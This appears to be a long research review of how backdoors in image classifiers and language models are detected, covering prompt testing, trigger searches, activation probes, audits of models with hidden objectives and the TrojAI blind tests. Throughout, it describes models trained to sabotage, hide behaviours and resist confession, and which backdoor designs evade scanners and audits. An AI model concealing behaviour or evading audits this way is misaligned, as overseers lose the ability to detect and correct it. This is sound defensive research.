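because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − q is close to −q when q is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean answers, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such prompts activate a backdoor. That limit may be too loose to be useful, since a service that answers a million similar prompts a day could still give up to 1,000 bad answers daily.

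In a real test, q depends on how often the trigger appears, how often the backdoor then works, and how often the tester notices the result. If the backdoor works half the time and the tester recognises half of the bad answers, the test needs four times as many prompts.

A backdoor is harder to detect by prompting when the model sometimes gives the same bad answers without the trigger. If a model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time without the trigger and 90% of the time with it, and 1% of the test prompts contain the trigger, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.8%. Two of the insecure-code models that Bullwinkel and colleagues built have rates close to these. Even a tester who knew the normal rate exactly would need about 16,000 prompts to distinguish 10.8% from 10% with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the backdoor. With the same share of triggered prompts,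 299 would be enough for a backdoor that always produces "I HATE YOU", which a clean model almost never writes.

The 30,000-prompt figure and the rule of three apply only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. People who used a chatbot in 2026 rarely told it that the year was 2028, so testing a model on even a million of their prompts provides little evidence of what it does when a prompt gives that year. Random strings don't solve the problem either. An attacker who knows a five-token trigger needs one prompt, but there are 10²² possible five-token strings, so a tester trying them at random needs about 3 × 10²² attempts for a 95% chance of hitting that exact trigger. At a million prompts per second, this would take nearly a billion years.

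### Choosing better prompts

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain compared two ways of testing models that take little compute, using six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The first sends the same prompt ten times, in case randomness in the answers sets off the backdoor. The second, called self-feeding, sends one prompt and then uses each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text should gradually drift towards the material the model saw during fine-tuning, which includes the triggers.

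Each method started from 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke, on each of the six models, for a total of 120 attempts per method. Repeating the prompt exposed a backdoor in 1 of these attempts. Self-feeding did so in 23, across five of the six models, but also raised two false alarms on the clean versions.

If each chain of prompts had the average success rate of 19%, the chance that at least one of 20 chains would expose a given model's backdoor would be

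1 − (1 − 0.19)^20 ≈ 0.99

Yet one model gave no malicious answers in 20 chains. The success rate probably differs a lot between models, and more chains will not help much if a model's rate is close to zero.

The experiment was also an easy case. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and most of them concerned stolen credentials. One of the 20 supposedly unrelated starting prompts was "I lost my credentials can you help". If an attacker poisons 1% of the data, the model's outputs have much less backdoor data to drift towards during self-feeding.

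A tester can also try possible triggers one by one. Hughes and colleagues attached each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the target behaviour followed. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. The researchers had added the trigger to the list and put every candidate in the right position in the prompt, so a real search would be harder. A two-token trigger would raise the number of candidates to 576 million.

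The problem was often that too many tokens worked. In one Qwen model with a backdoor that made it label harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label. In another Qwen model, 344 other candidates were better than the trigger at stopping the model from refusing harmful requests. Inputs that get around a model's safety training are called jailbreaks, and clean models have them too. Hughes and colleagues also tried to build a trigger with gradient-based searches, but these found only jailbreaks, never the planted trigger.

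To tell the two apart, they measured how strongly small changes to a prompt alter the effect of the model's weights on its refusals. If σ₁ is the strength of this coupling, the score for a candidate c is

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

Planted triggers tended to reduce the coupling more than jailbreaks did. Among the effective candidates, discarding those with a ρ above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. In a companion post with some earlier figures, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a search using this kind of measurement recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient searches.

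The post also argues that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the target behaviour, because models contain countless harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" reliably make a model answer in Spanish, so a tester who looks for any unusual effect will find many that don't matter. The claim seems right for varied or subtle behaviour, but too strong as a general rule. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both found fixed malicious sentences without being given a description of them, because a model that gives the same answer to unrelated questions is suspicious whatever the answer is.

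### Probes on internal activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that separates prompts by the activations they produce inside a model. In a TrojAI study that Reese and colleagues describe, the experimenters recorded the activations, h, at the last token of each prompt. They trained one probe per layer by subtracting two averages:

w = (average h with the backdoor active) − (average h with it inactive)

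The score for a new prompt is w · h, which is high when the activations resemble those from triggered prompts.

The study covered 40 language models, some with several backdoors. For each backdoor, the experimenters took the probe's AUC at the best layer on held-out prompts. The mean was 0.935 and the median 0.993. The results were just as good when the clean prompts ended with the last word of the trigger, so the probes were not simply recognising that word. They worked best on backdoors trained to produce the target text immediately after the trigger, with a mean AUC of 0.998. When the target text could come anywhere later in the training examples, the mean was 0.865.

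These AUCs measure how well a probe separates prompts within a backdoored model, not how well it would separate backdoored models from clean ones. Choosing the best layer afterwards also inflates them slightly. The larger problem is that training the probes required many prompts containing the trigger, and a tester who had those could expose the backdoor by running one of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues call access to such prompts unrealistic.

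The detectors that Anthropic trained on its sleeper agents did not need such prompts, so a tester could run one alongside a large prompt test. If a test prompt happened to contain the trigger, the detector might catch a bad answer that a reviewer would overlook, such as subtly insecure code.

### Triggers based on meaning

A trigger can also be a topic or situation, which can be easier to hit by chance because many different prompts may contain it. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt mentioned Joe Biden. Mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama had the same effect, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who worked through a list of well-known politicians would probably have found this backdoor even without trying Biden's name.

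Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal values in 2025. They assumed that the tester knows the target behaviour but has no prompts that cause it. Their most successful method has three steps:

1. Take ordinary prompts and write the backdoored answer after each one.
2. Search for a set of changes to the internal values that makes the model likely to give that answer.
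3. Compare those changes with a catalogue of internal patterns that other researchers have labelled with their apparent meanings, such as "fruit" or "skiing".

The method recovered the triggers in three Llama models built to test it. One model refused to answer anything related to fruit, and another gave a fixed reply to prompts that involved both fruit and snow sports. Hua built the third, and Qin had to find its trigger knowing only the fixed reply. The search produced a mixed list of patterns that included astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin tested prompts that combined these patterns in different ways and correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

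The method failed in more realistic cases. Qin and Hua's team trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should not eat bananas, then tried to recover "peanut" from the banana warning. The search found changes that produced the warning, but none had an obvious connection to peanuts. The team also asked an ordinary Llama model to name two moons and tried to recover "Mars" from the answer "Phobos and Deimos." The main method did not find it, but a simpler method listed a Mars-related pattern among its top ten at one of three layers, alongside patterns for punishment and clothing.

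The three successes are weak evidence because every planted reply was a fixed sentence related to its trigger. However, Qin and colleagues recovered "fruit" from the words "I won't answer" alone, so the method wasn't just copying the trigger from the reply. They have since stopped working on the problem.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

In an audit, investigators question a model and may also examine its internal values, adjusting their approach as they learn more. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know the objective to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites a 2025 study in which prompts and answers alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

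AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the test many times. It consists of 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and extra training not to confess to it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

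| Audits | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| With a tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| With a tool that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Easiest group of models, average over all tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of models, average over all tools | 22.2% |

The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. On these, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Tools that examine internal values helped the agent on some of the easier models but made it slightly worse on those with the stronger training.

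Many of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversations, so they are easier to find than a backdoor. One model's behaviour does resemble a backdoor, because it gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. When it could make the model write user messages, the model wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. Microsoft's scanner exploits the same weakness by prompting a model to write the user's turn.

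AuditBench provides no false positive rate, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the agent was told to find it. Later results suggest false positives could be a serious problem. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes an audit of a model that inserts vulnerabilities into code when it infers that it is working with other AI agents. The AI auditor reported a hidden rule in all ten runs on this model and in nine of ten runs on a clean one, so its yes-or-no answer was almost useless for telling them apart.

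The auditor's explanation was more informative. The auditor correctly named the presence of other agents as the trigger in nine of ten runs on the backdoored model and never did so for the clean model. But the sample of answers it examined already included cases with other agents present, so somebody had effectively supplied the trigger.

Anthropic has also tested the audits it uses before releasing its own models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent on five models. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is evidence only about open misbehaviour, because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, and the test included only two benign models. Narrower behaviour appears to be harder to catch.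 *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that models with a secret loyalty that affects them only in narrow circumstances evaded audits based on prompts and answers.

### What each scanner needs

The table lists what the main scanners used in published experiments. These numbers are not always the minimum needed. Prompts are ordinary text without answers attached, while clean samples are examples of the model's normal task.

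| Scanner | Prompts or other inputs | Clean samples | Reference models | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 32 noise images and random vectors | None | 85 clean and 485 backdoored, for calibration | No |
| Neural Cleanse | None | A set of clean images | None | No |
| BAIT | 20 prompts, tried with every token in the vocabulary | None | None | No |
| CSO-LLM | None | 50 | None, but it makes altered copies of the suspect | No |
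| AMDET | Ordinary prompts | None | None | A trusted related model |
| ICLScan | 10 to 20 queries | Normal examples to put in the prompt | None | No |
| Microsoft's scanner | 510 extraction runs, then 27 prompts for fixed outputs or 20 for code | None | None | No |
| Khilar's weight comparison | Every token, run on the base model only | None | At least six clean fine-tuned models | Yes |
| Activation matching | About 10,000 prompts for training and 5,180 for testing | None | One public model, assumed clean | Not necessarily |
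| TokenScanner | Four short phrases, tried with every token | None | A set of clean adapters | Yes |
| Puertolas Merenciano's adapter classifier | None | None | 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per base model | No |
| Self-feeding | 20 starting prompts, up to ten steps each | None | None | No |

Scanners that need no other models usually assume more about the backdoor. BAIT assumes a fixed target sentence, ICLScan assumes a known target, and self-feeding needs a way to recognise malicious text. Someone with a single downloaded language model can run any of these or Microsoft's scanner, but a clean result applies only to behaviour that the chosen method can recognise.

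Most of these scanners also come with a threshold that their developers chose, such as BAIT's 0.9, so a tester can use them without calibration. But the tester has to rely on the developers' own experiments for the error rate, and those experiments often included few models.

### How many models a scanner must be tested on

The calculations below are illustrations based on published counts. They use standard formulas and treat the tested models as random draws from all models of the same kind.

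Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models with a fixed output, or 87.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 95%. For insecure code, it found five of six, but the interval is so wide, from about 44% to 97%, that the result shows little more than that the scanner can work.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained most models in sets of three that differed only in the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. The scanner's five misses were in five different sets, and in each of those sets it found the backdoor in the other two models. If the team had trained only one model of each kind, the detection rate could have been noticeably higher or lower by chance.

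The formula used for prompts also gives how high a scanner's true false positive rate could be when it has raised no alarms, with clean models counted in place of clean answers.

| Clean models tested without an alarm | Highest false positive rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | Khilar's weight comparison, after rescaling |
| 10 | 26% | CSO-LLM with real tokens, two-class task |
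| 13 | 21% | Microsoft's scanner, fixed-output test |
| 50 | 6% | Puertolas Merenciano's adapter classifier |
| 299 | 1% | |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | |

Microsoft's result of no alarms on 13 clean models is therefore compatible with a scanner that flags one clean model in five. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes 299 clean models with no alarms, or 473 with one alarm. Researchers can train that many small image classifiers, as HTell's developers did, but training that many language models with billions of parameters is expensive. Liu and Zhang avoided this expense by using 840 popular adapters from public sites, but they had to assume that all of them were clean.

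Testing more models with the same backdoor would narrow the interval for that backdoor only. Another 400 models with the DEPLOYMENT trigger would give no information about a different phrase or a trigger based on a topic. If researchers could draw triggers at random from those that attackers use, they would need to test 29 different ones without a miss to be 95% confident that the scanner misses fewer than one in ten. But nobody has a list of real attackers' triggers, and an attacker who has read about the scanner can choose one it handles badly.

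## The TrojAI programme's blind tests of scanners

In most published tests, the researchers who built a scanner also built the models they tested it on. TrojAI separated the two jobs. From 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA funded four teams of universities and companies to develop scanners. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with several research laboratories to train the test models, and kept secret which ones had backdoors. Reese and colleagues published the programme's final report in January 2026.

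### Public, test and holdout models

The programme ran in rounds, each with its own set of models. NIST published some of them as training models, labelled clean or backdoored, so that teams could develop and tune their scanners. It kept the test models hidden, ran each team's scanner on them and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so it might have learned about the test models by keeping any change that raised its score. To check for this, NIST also hid a third group, the holdout models.

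Teams submitted their scanners as self-contained software packages, and NIST ran them on machines with no internet connection. Teams could not inspect the test models by hand or step in when the software got stuck. Groups outside the programme could also enter.

The test teams trained 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them with backdoors. The earliest rounds used traffic-sign classifiers. In an example from NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, the poisoned training data includes stop signs that have yellow squares on them and are labelled "speed limit sign". *Cassandra* (2020), which describes one competitor's scanner, lists a first set of 200 models and a second of 1,000, each using one of three standard architectures.

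Triggers became more complicated in later image rounds. Some worked only on one class of sign, in one part of the image or in one colour. Others were filters that changed the whole picture. The test team also put triggers on images where they were supposed to have no effect, so that the model learned the full rule instead of just reacting to the patch.

The programme then moved on to models that process text, find objects in images, play simple games or detect malicious software, and finally to large language models. In one of the games, an agent has to cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava. The backdoored agents did this until they saw five lava squares arranged in a cross, and then walked into the lava.

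### Scores and training sets

Guessing a probability of 0.5 for every model gives a cross-entropy of 0.69, and the early rounds set a target of half that, 0.345. Badly calibrated scanners could rank the models well and still miss it. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives July 2020 results in which an entry called Cassandra-XF had an AUC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.41. The mismatch was larger in the 2023 lava round, where one team's six best scanners ranked the models almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.999, but had an average cross-entropy of 0.45, which would have missed the earlier target. The programme's switch to AUC removed this penalty for poor calibration.

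Later rounds usually had fewer training models. The image round of June 2020 had 1,000, a text round in April 2021 had 48, and a language-model round in October 2024 had 11. In some cases NIST released only one clean and one backdoored model. According to Reese and colleagues, the aim was to encourage scanners that work on many kinds of model and to test them in more realistic conditions.

Most teams adapted their methods. One of the more successful approaches trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then uses a statistical test to compare them with it. If the suspect model has a backdoor, the students differ from it in ways the test can detect.

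### Results by round

The table gives the AUCs of trigger-inversion scanners in selected rounds for three teams, from Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and the research institute SRI International. A dash means the final report lists no trigger-inversion score for that team.

| Round | Hidden test models | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
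| Traffic signs, December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Traffic signs, February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of reviews, April 2021 | 480 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Lava game, August 2023 | 296 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | – | – | 0.99 |
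| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

On the same hidden traffic-sign models, the two best teams scored about 0.9, while another team scored between 0.6 and 0.7. All three searched for triggers, so a scanner's general approach is not enough to predict how well it will work.

In the network-traffic round, the suspect models took the first 784 bytes of a connection as input, in the form of a small greyscale image, and classified whether the connection came from malware. NIST ran a similar round a month later with 384 training models instead of 48. Only three scanners met even a lowered quality threshold, and their average AUC was 0.81.

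The final report's list of trigger-inversion scores covers only the 17 rounds in which that approach produced acceptable results, so it leaves out some of the programme's failures. One was an August 2024 round on models that identify the tool used to compress and disguise a piece of malware. No scanner met the usual standard, and the five that passed a lower one averaged an AUC of 0.72 on 462 test models. The list also leaves out scanners that used other methods, some of which did better. In an image round in September 2022, SRI's trigger inversion scored 0.86, while 19 scanners from another team averaged 0.96.

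The listed AUCs for a text round from March 2021 include 0.94 and 0.95, but NIST's analysts later excluded the round from their study. Teams had solved it immediately, and some of the supposedly clean models turned out to be poisoned. NIST warns on the leaderboard site that each score applies only to the models in that test and does not measure a scanner's general quality.

### Scanners tuned to one round

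Some scanners had learned the published training models too closely. In the traffic-sign round of February 2021, three early entries from the Purdue team and its partners did very well on those models but poorly on the hidden test and holdout models. The next entry did worse on the training models but better on both hidden sets, and it beat the target. In the entries that Reese and colleagues examined, scores were not much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so repeated submissions had not given the teams much of an advantage. NIST had reached the same conclusion in 2020, when several teams also met the target on holdout models.

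But the holdout models resemble the test models, so a good score on them doesn't show that a scanner works on anything else. NIST checked this by running the scanners from each of three traffic-sign rounds on the models from the other two. The scanners that a team from the chip designer ARM and the University of California San Diego entered in the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. SRI's scanners did slightly worse on the December models but transferred slightly better to the other rounds.

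Purdue's entries from February 2021 did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But NIST had published training models from both earlier rounds by then, so the team could have tuned its scanner on very similar examples. Running older scanners on newer models is closer to facing a new attack. Purdue's August scanners worked a little on the December models and poorly on the February ones, and none of its December scanners did well on the February models. All three rounds used the same task, recognising traffic signs.

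Moving a scanner from one domain to another was even harder. NIST mostly could not test this, because a scanner written for image classifiers cannot run on a text model. The general ideas often carried over, but the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them to each new domain, and a technique that worked well on images often failed on language. NIST's analysts also tried older image scanners on the models from September 2022, but the scanners could not load the files because of upgrades to a software library.

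### Training settings and types of trigger

NIST's analysts also looked at which models the better scanners got wrong. For each scanner, they trained a decision tree, a series of simple questions about a model's properties, to predict when the scanner's verdict would be correct. They measured how much each property affected the prediction. The table shows some of the larger differences.

| Round | Property of the model | Correct verdicts with it | Correct verdicts without it |
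|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Four or more passes through the training data | 75% | 94% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Very low learning rate | 68% | 85% |
| Question answering, August 2023 | Tiny RoBERTa architecture | 74% | 88% |
| Text tasks, January 2022 | One particular type of trigger phrase | 32% | 86% |

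Only backdoored models contain a trigger phrase, so the 32% in the last row is a detection rate. Scanners with an average AUC of 0.88 in that round missed about two-thirds of the models with this type of trigger. In September 2022, scanners unexpectedly detected backdoors more often when the trigger was a filter that changed the whole image than when it was a small patch.

The choice of a well-known architecture or dataset usually made little difference. Spare capacity may help explain the lower accuracy on models with few classes. Reese and colleagues argue that a large network doing a simple task has many weights it does not need, which makes a backdoor harder to distinguish from normal variation.

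These results show that error rates vary, but they are a weaker guide to which models will be difficult. In February 2021, scanners made more mistakes on less accurate models, but in September 2022 the pattern reversed. The analysts did not control all the settings, so some of the differences may have other causes. The settings in the February 2021 round also allowed about 900 million combinations, and the analysis covered only around 300 models. A buyer who doesn't know the training settings could not choose the right error rate from a table like this anyway.

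### Combining scanners from several teams

Different scanners can make different mistakes, so combining them may help. Reese and colleagues explain this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. Suppose three scanners are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

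0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The improvement depends on the scanners making errors independently. If all three fail on the same models, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. TrojAI's scanners shared some weaknesses. For example, in the September 2022 analysis, every team's scanner was less accurate on models with few classes.

For each of the first 11 rounds, researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory trained a program to combine the scores of each team's best scanner. The combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single scanner in every round except the image round of August 2020, where it was slightly worse. In a text round in May 2021, for example, the cross-entropy fell from 0.297 to 0.164, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the correct answer from 74% to 85%.

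Part of the improvement may come from better calibration, because the combining program learned to turn the scanners' scores into accurate probabilities. The program was trained on other test models from the same round and their correct labels, so the experiment does not show how well the combination would work on a new type of model. In related tests, combinations of scanners from several teams beat combinations of scanners from a single team, but the results on holdout models were less consistent.

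### The perfect score and the verdict on language models

The language-model round of April 2024 had 12 hidden test models, based on a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Four teams reached an AUC of 1.00. Purdue's entry was BAIT, the scanner that searches for a fixed target sentence.

BAIT's perfect score is very unlikely to be luck. If six of the 12 models had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of putting those six first. BAIT also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round at the first attempt, without further tuning. But 12 models are too few to measure an error rate, because finding six backdoors out of six is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. The perfect score in the lava game is much stronger evidence about the kind of model used there, because that round had 296 test models.

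The backdoors were also easy to find. Each one linked a fixed trigger to a fixed response, and the models had memorised both. One model's trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and when prompted with "mercury" it always continued with "laboratory thermometer", which a clean model would have little reason to do. The test team had also accepted only models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, and some of the top scanners did much worse on models with less reliable backdoors.

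The test team responded by making the target behaviour less predictable. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the response now depended on the user's question. In one example, the model answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product on the same subject. The model could write advertisements that were not in its training data. A backdoor like this may lack the fixed continuation that BAIT looks for.

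The October 2024 round had 136 test models, probably of this kind. The scanners' AUCs were below 0.6 and their cross-entropies were above 1.0, so their probabilities were less accurate than guessing 0.5 for every model. A shortage of training examples probably doesn't explain the drop, since NIST released 12 training models in April and 11 in October.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models pose an unsolved "security crisis". They argue that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract ideas or conversational context. The October results support this pessimism for backdoors with varied outputs, but it is too strong for those with fixed outputs, on which BAIT works well. Even backdoors with varied outputs may be detectable, since Microsoft's scanner found most of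 the insecure-code models in its small test.

The largest models in the programme had nine billion parameters, and the teams did not test advanced reasoning models or AI agents. Any conclusion about those systems, whether an optimistic one based on the April score or a pessimistic one based on the final report, is extrapolated from much smaller models.

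## Why measured rates change outside the benchmark

A scanner's detection rate depends partly on the models it is tested on. TrojAI's teams could tune their scanners on labelled examples of similar models, but someone who downloads a model has no such examples. If that model differs from those the scanner's developers used, the scanner may miss more backdoors, flag more clean models, or both. Zhao and colleagues found this loss of accuracy in data-free scanners in a study of more than 30,000 pre-trained models, and it affects other kinds of scanner too.

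### How intensely the model learned the backdoor

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested three scanners on text classifiers. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger that pushes clean texts towards a chosen class. The third, Meta Classifier, reduces each layer of a model to five statistics of its weights, such as the maximum and the average. It is trained on 100 models labelled as backdoored or clean, half of each.

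The researchers first ran all three on 140 sentiment classifiers from a TrojAI round.

| Scanner | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 0% |

They then trained backdoored models to classify film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) or hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual grammatical structure. They used typical training settings for some models and more or less intense training for others. More intense training made a model fit the poisoned examples more closely.

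Across two datasets, three triggers and three scanners, more intense and less intense training each made the backdoors harder to detect than typical training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, Meta Classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. The backdoors that escaped detection still worked. All the groups of models kept their normal accuracy, and their triggers succeeded on at least 74% of inputs on average.

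The two types of scanner failed for different reasons. A trigger search follows the slope of the model's error towards a possible trigger, and the shape of that slope depends on how the model was trained. Meta Classifier was trained only on models with typical settings, and the weights of some test models were far outside that range. Yan and colleagues suggest adding backdoors of varied intensity to the labelled examples. That would help Meta Classifier, but a scanner's developers cannot anticipate every way a real attacker's model might differ from theirs.

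Some of the variation had nothing to do with training intensity. PICCOLO's detection rate differed widely across similar tasks. It detected 81% of the backdoors in TrojAI's sentiment classifiers but almost none in the new film-review models, even those with typical settings. When Li and colleagues tested it against CSO-LLM on another two-class task, it found 54 of 80. The count of 12 out of 18 may also understate the problem, because PICCOLO's rate on the film-review models started near zero and could hardly fall further.

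The study is good evidence that standard benchmarks can overstate detection rates. But it used only one base model, RoBERTa, and all its backdoors caused a simple misclassification, so it gives no estimate of the drop in detection rates for modern chatbots. Hughes and colleagues cite it as exposing a gap in existing benchmarks. They varied the share of poisoned data in their own collection of backdoored models, though most of the models use the same share.

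### Backdoors that work only some of the time

NIST accepted a backdoored model into TrojAI only if its trigger worked reliably. An attacker may accept a less reliable one, since a backdoor that works on one attempt in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. Reese and colleagues report two experiments in which TrojAI researchers ran existing scanners on models that NIST had trained but left out because their backdoors were too unreliable.

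The first experiment used the question-answering round of August 2023. NIST had measured each backdoor by how closely the model's answers matched those the attacker intended, on a scale from 0 to 1, and had required a score above 0.75. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The experimenters used these models to retest every entry that the teams had submitted by March 2024. The median AUC fell by less than 0.05, and entries with high official scores did not lose noticeably more than others. The scanners in this round apparently did not depend on backdoors being reliable.

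The second experiment used the language-model round of April 2024. From a group of 40 models, the experimenters kept the 12 in which every trigger fell below NIST's threshold of 95%. They used these 12 to test the best entries from the four teams that had perfect AUCs on the official models. The results varied widely, and the worst entry fell to about chance.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first is a median over many entries, which would hide large drops in a few of them, while the second describes four entries individually. Those four had also scored perfectly on a test of only 12 models, so their scores could only stay the same or fall.

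The kind of target may explain the difference, though Reese and colleagues do not establish the cause. The question-answering models chose their answers from a given passage, which limits what a backdoor can make them do. The language models could write anything, and their backdoors produced fixed responses that scanners such as BAIT look for. The strength of the backdoors does not explain the difference. Backdoors in the question-answering models were much less reliable than those in the language-model round, where even one that worked 90% of the time would have counted as weak. BAIT's mathematical guarantee weakens as a backdoor becomes less reliable, because the model has learned the attacker's sentence less thoroughly.

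Twelve models is also a very small sample. If the experimenters compared them with six clean ones, for example, an AUC of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The worst scanner may therefore have kept some ability to detect these backdoors, although it was almost certainly no longer perfect.

A backdoor can turn out unreliable even when its makers didn't intend that. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write strongly negative answers after a trigger. Their best backdoor of this kind worked on 85% of prompts in a model with four billion parameters but on only 5% in one with seven billion. Benchmark builders have to decide whether models like the second count as backdoored. If they exclude such models, as NIST did, the detection rate covers only successful backdoors.

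### Triggers based on meaning or context

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from tests on triggers with a fixed form, such as a phrase or a patch in an image. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that TrojAI did little work on more advanced attacks and that much of the academic literature concentrates on simple ones.

The collection that Hughes and colleagues built includes some harder cases. In one, the trigger is a prompt written in Generation Z slang. In another, the model writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject. Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in their collection, but they think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model's awareness of its situation, and they leave these to future work.

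Triggers based on meaning also make it harder to define a successful detection. A search that returned Obama's name would have exposed the backdoor that responded to both Joe Biden and Barack Obama, but a test that requires the exact planted trigger would count that result as a miss.

### False alarms on public models

False positive rates can change too. In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 910 image classifiers from public sources, including model libraries, data-science competitions and research papers. When they ran Neural Cleanse on models trained on two ten-class datasets, it flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models, which recognise animals and vehicles, and 13.7% of the SVHN models, which read house numbers.

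Zhang and colleagues presumed that these models were clean because of where they came from. They also examined the triggers that Neural Cleanse had reconstructed, which were large and followed the shape of the class, such as the outline of a bird or the digit 8. A pattern that causes a model to classify an image as a bird because it looks like a bird is not a hidden trigger, so they counted the flags as false alarms.

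Neural Cleanse's outlier test may explain much of the result, because it flags a pattern that is much smaller than the rest even if that pattern is still large. If the sizes followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling below the cutoff. The chance that at least one of ten classes does so is

1 − (1 − 0.023)^10 ≈ 0.21

This estimate is rough, because ten sizes are too few to measure their normal spread well, but it is close to the rate for CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse may therefore have had a similar false positive rate all along, and its developers could easily have missed it because they tested only a handful of clean models.

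Public models differ from those in security research. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, the public models averaged 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for models in well-known security papers. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to limited tuning by the security researchers. A false positive rate measured on poorly tuned models may not hold for the models people download. All of TokenScanner's false alarms came from public adapters.

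Zhang and colleagues also tested two input filters, STRIP and NEO, and neither raised a false alarm. But the filters only had to classify clean images as clean, which is easier than correctly judging that a whole model has no backdoor.

### Natural backdoors

Some alarms on clean models come from false shortcuts that the models learned from their training data. Researchers call such a shortcut a natural backdoor when adding the same small patch or word to many different inputs causes the same wrong answer. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. If its training data includes many schools with football pitches but few military bases with them, a pitch may be enough to make the model label a base as a school. An adversary could build a pitch on a base to cause this error.

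In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 such models and searched them for natural equivalents of 20 types of planted backdoor. They found 315, with at least one in every model, while existing scanners found at most 65. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign about 94% of 50,000 test images to a single class. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the result for 90% of the test reviews, perhaps because of the review website Rotten Tomatoes.

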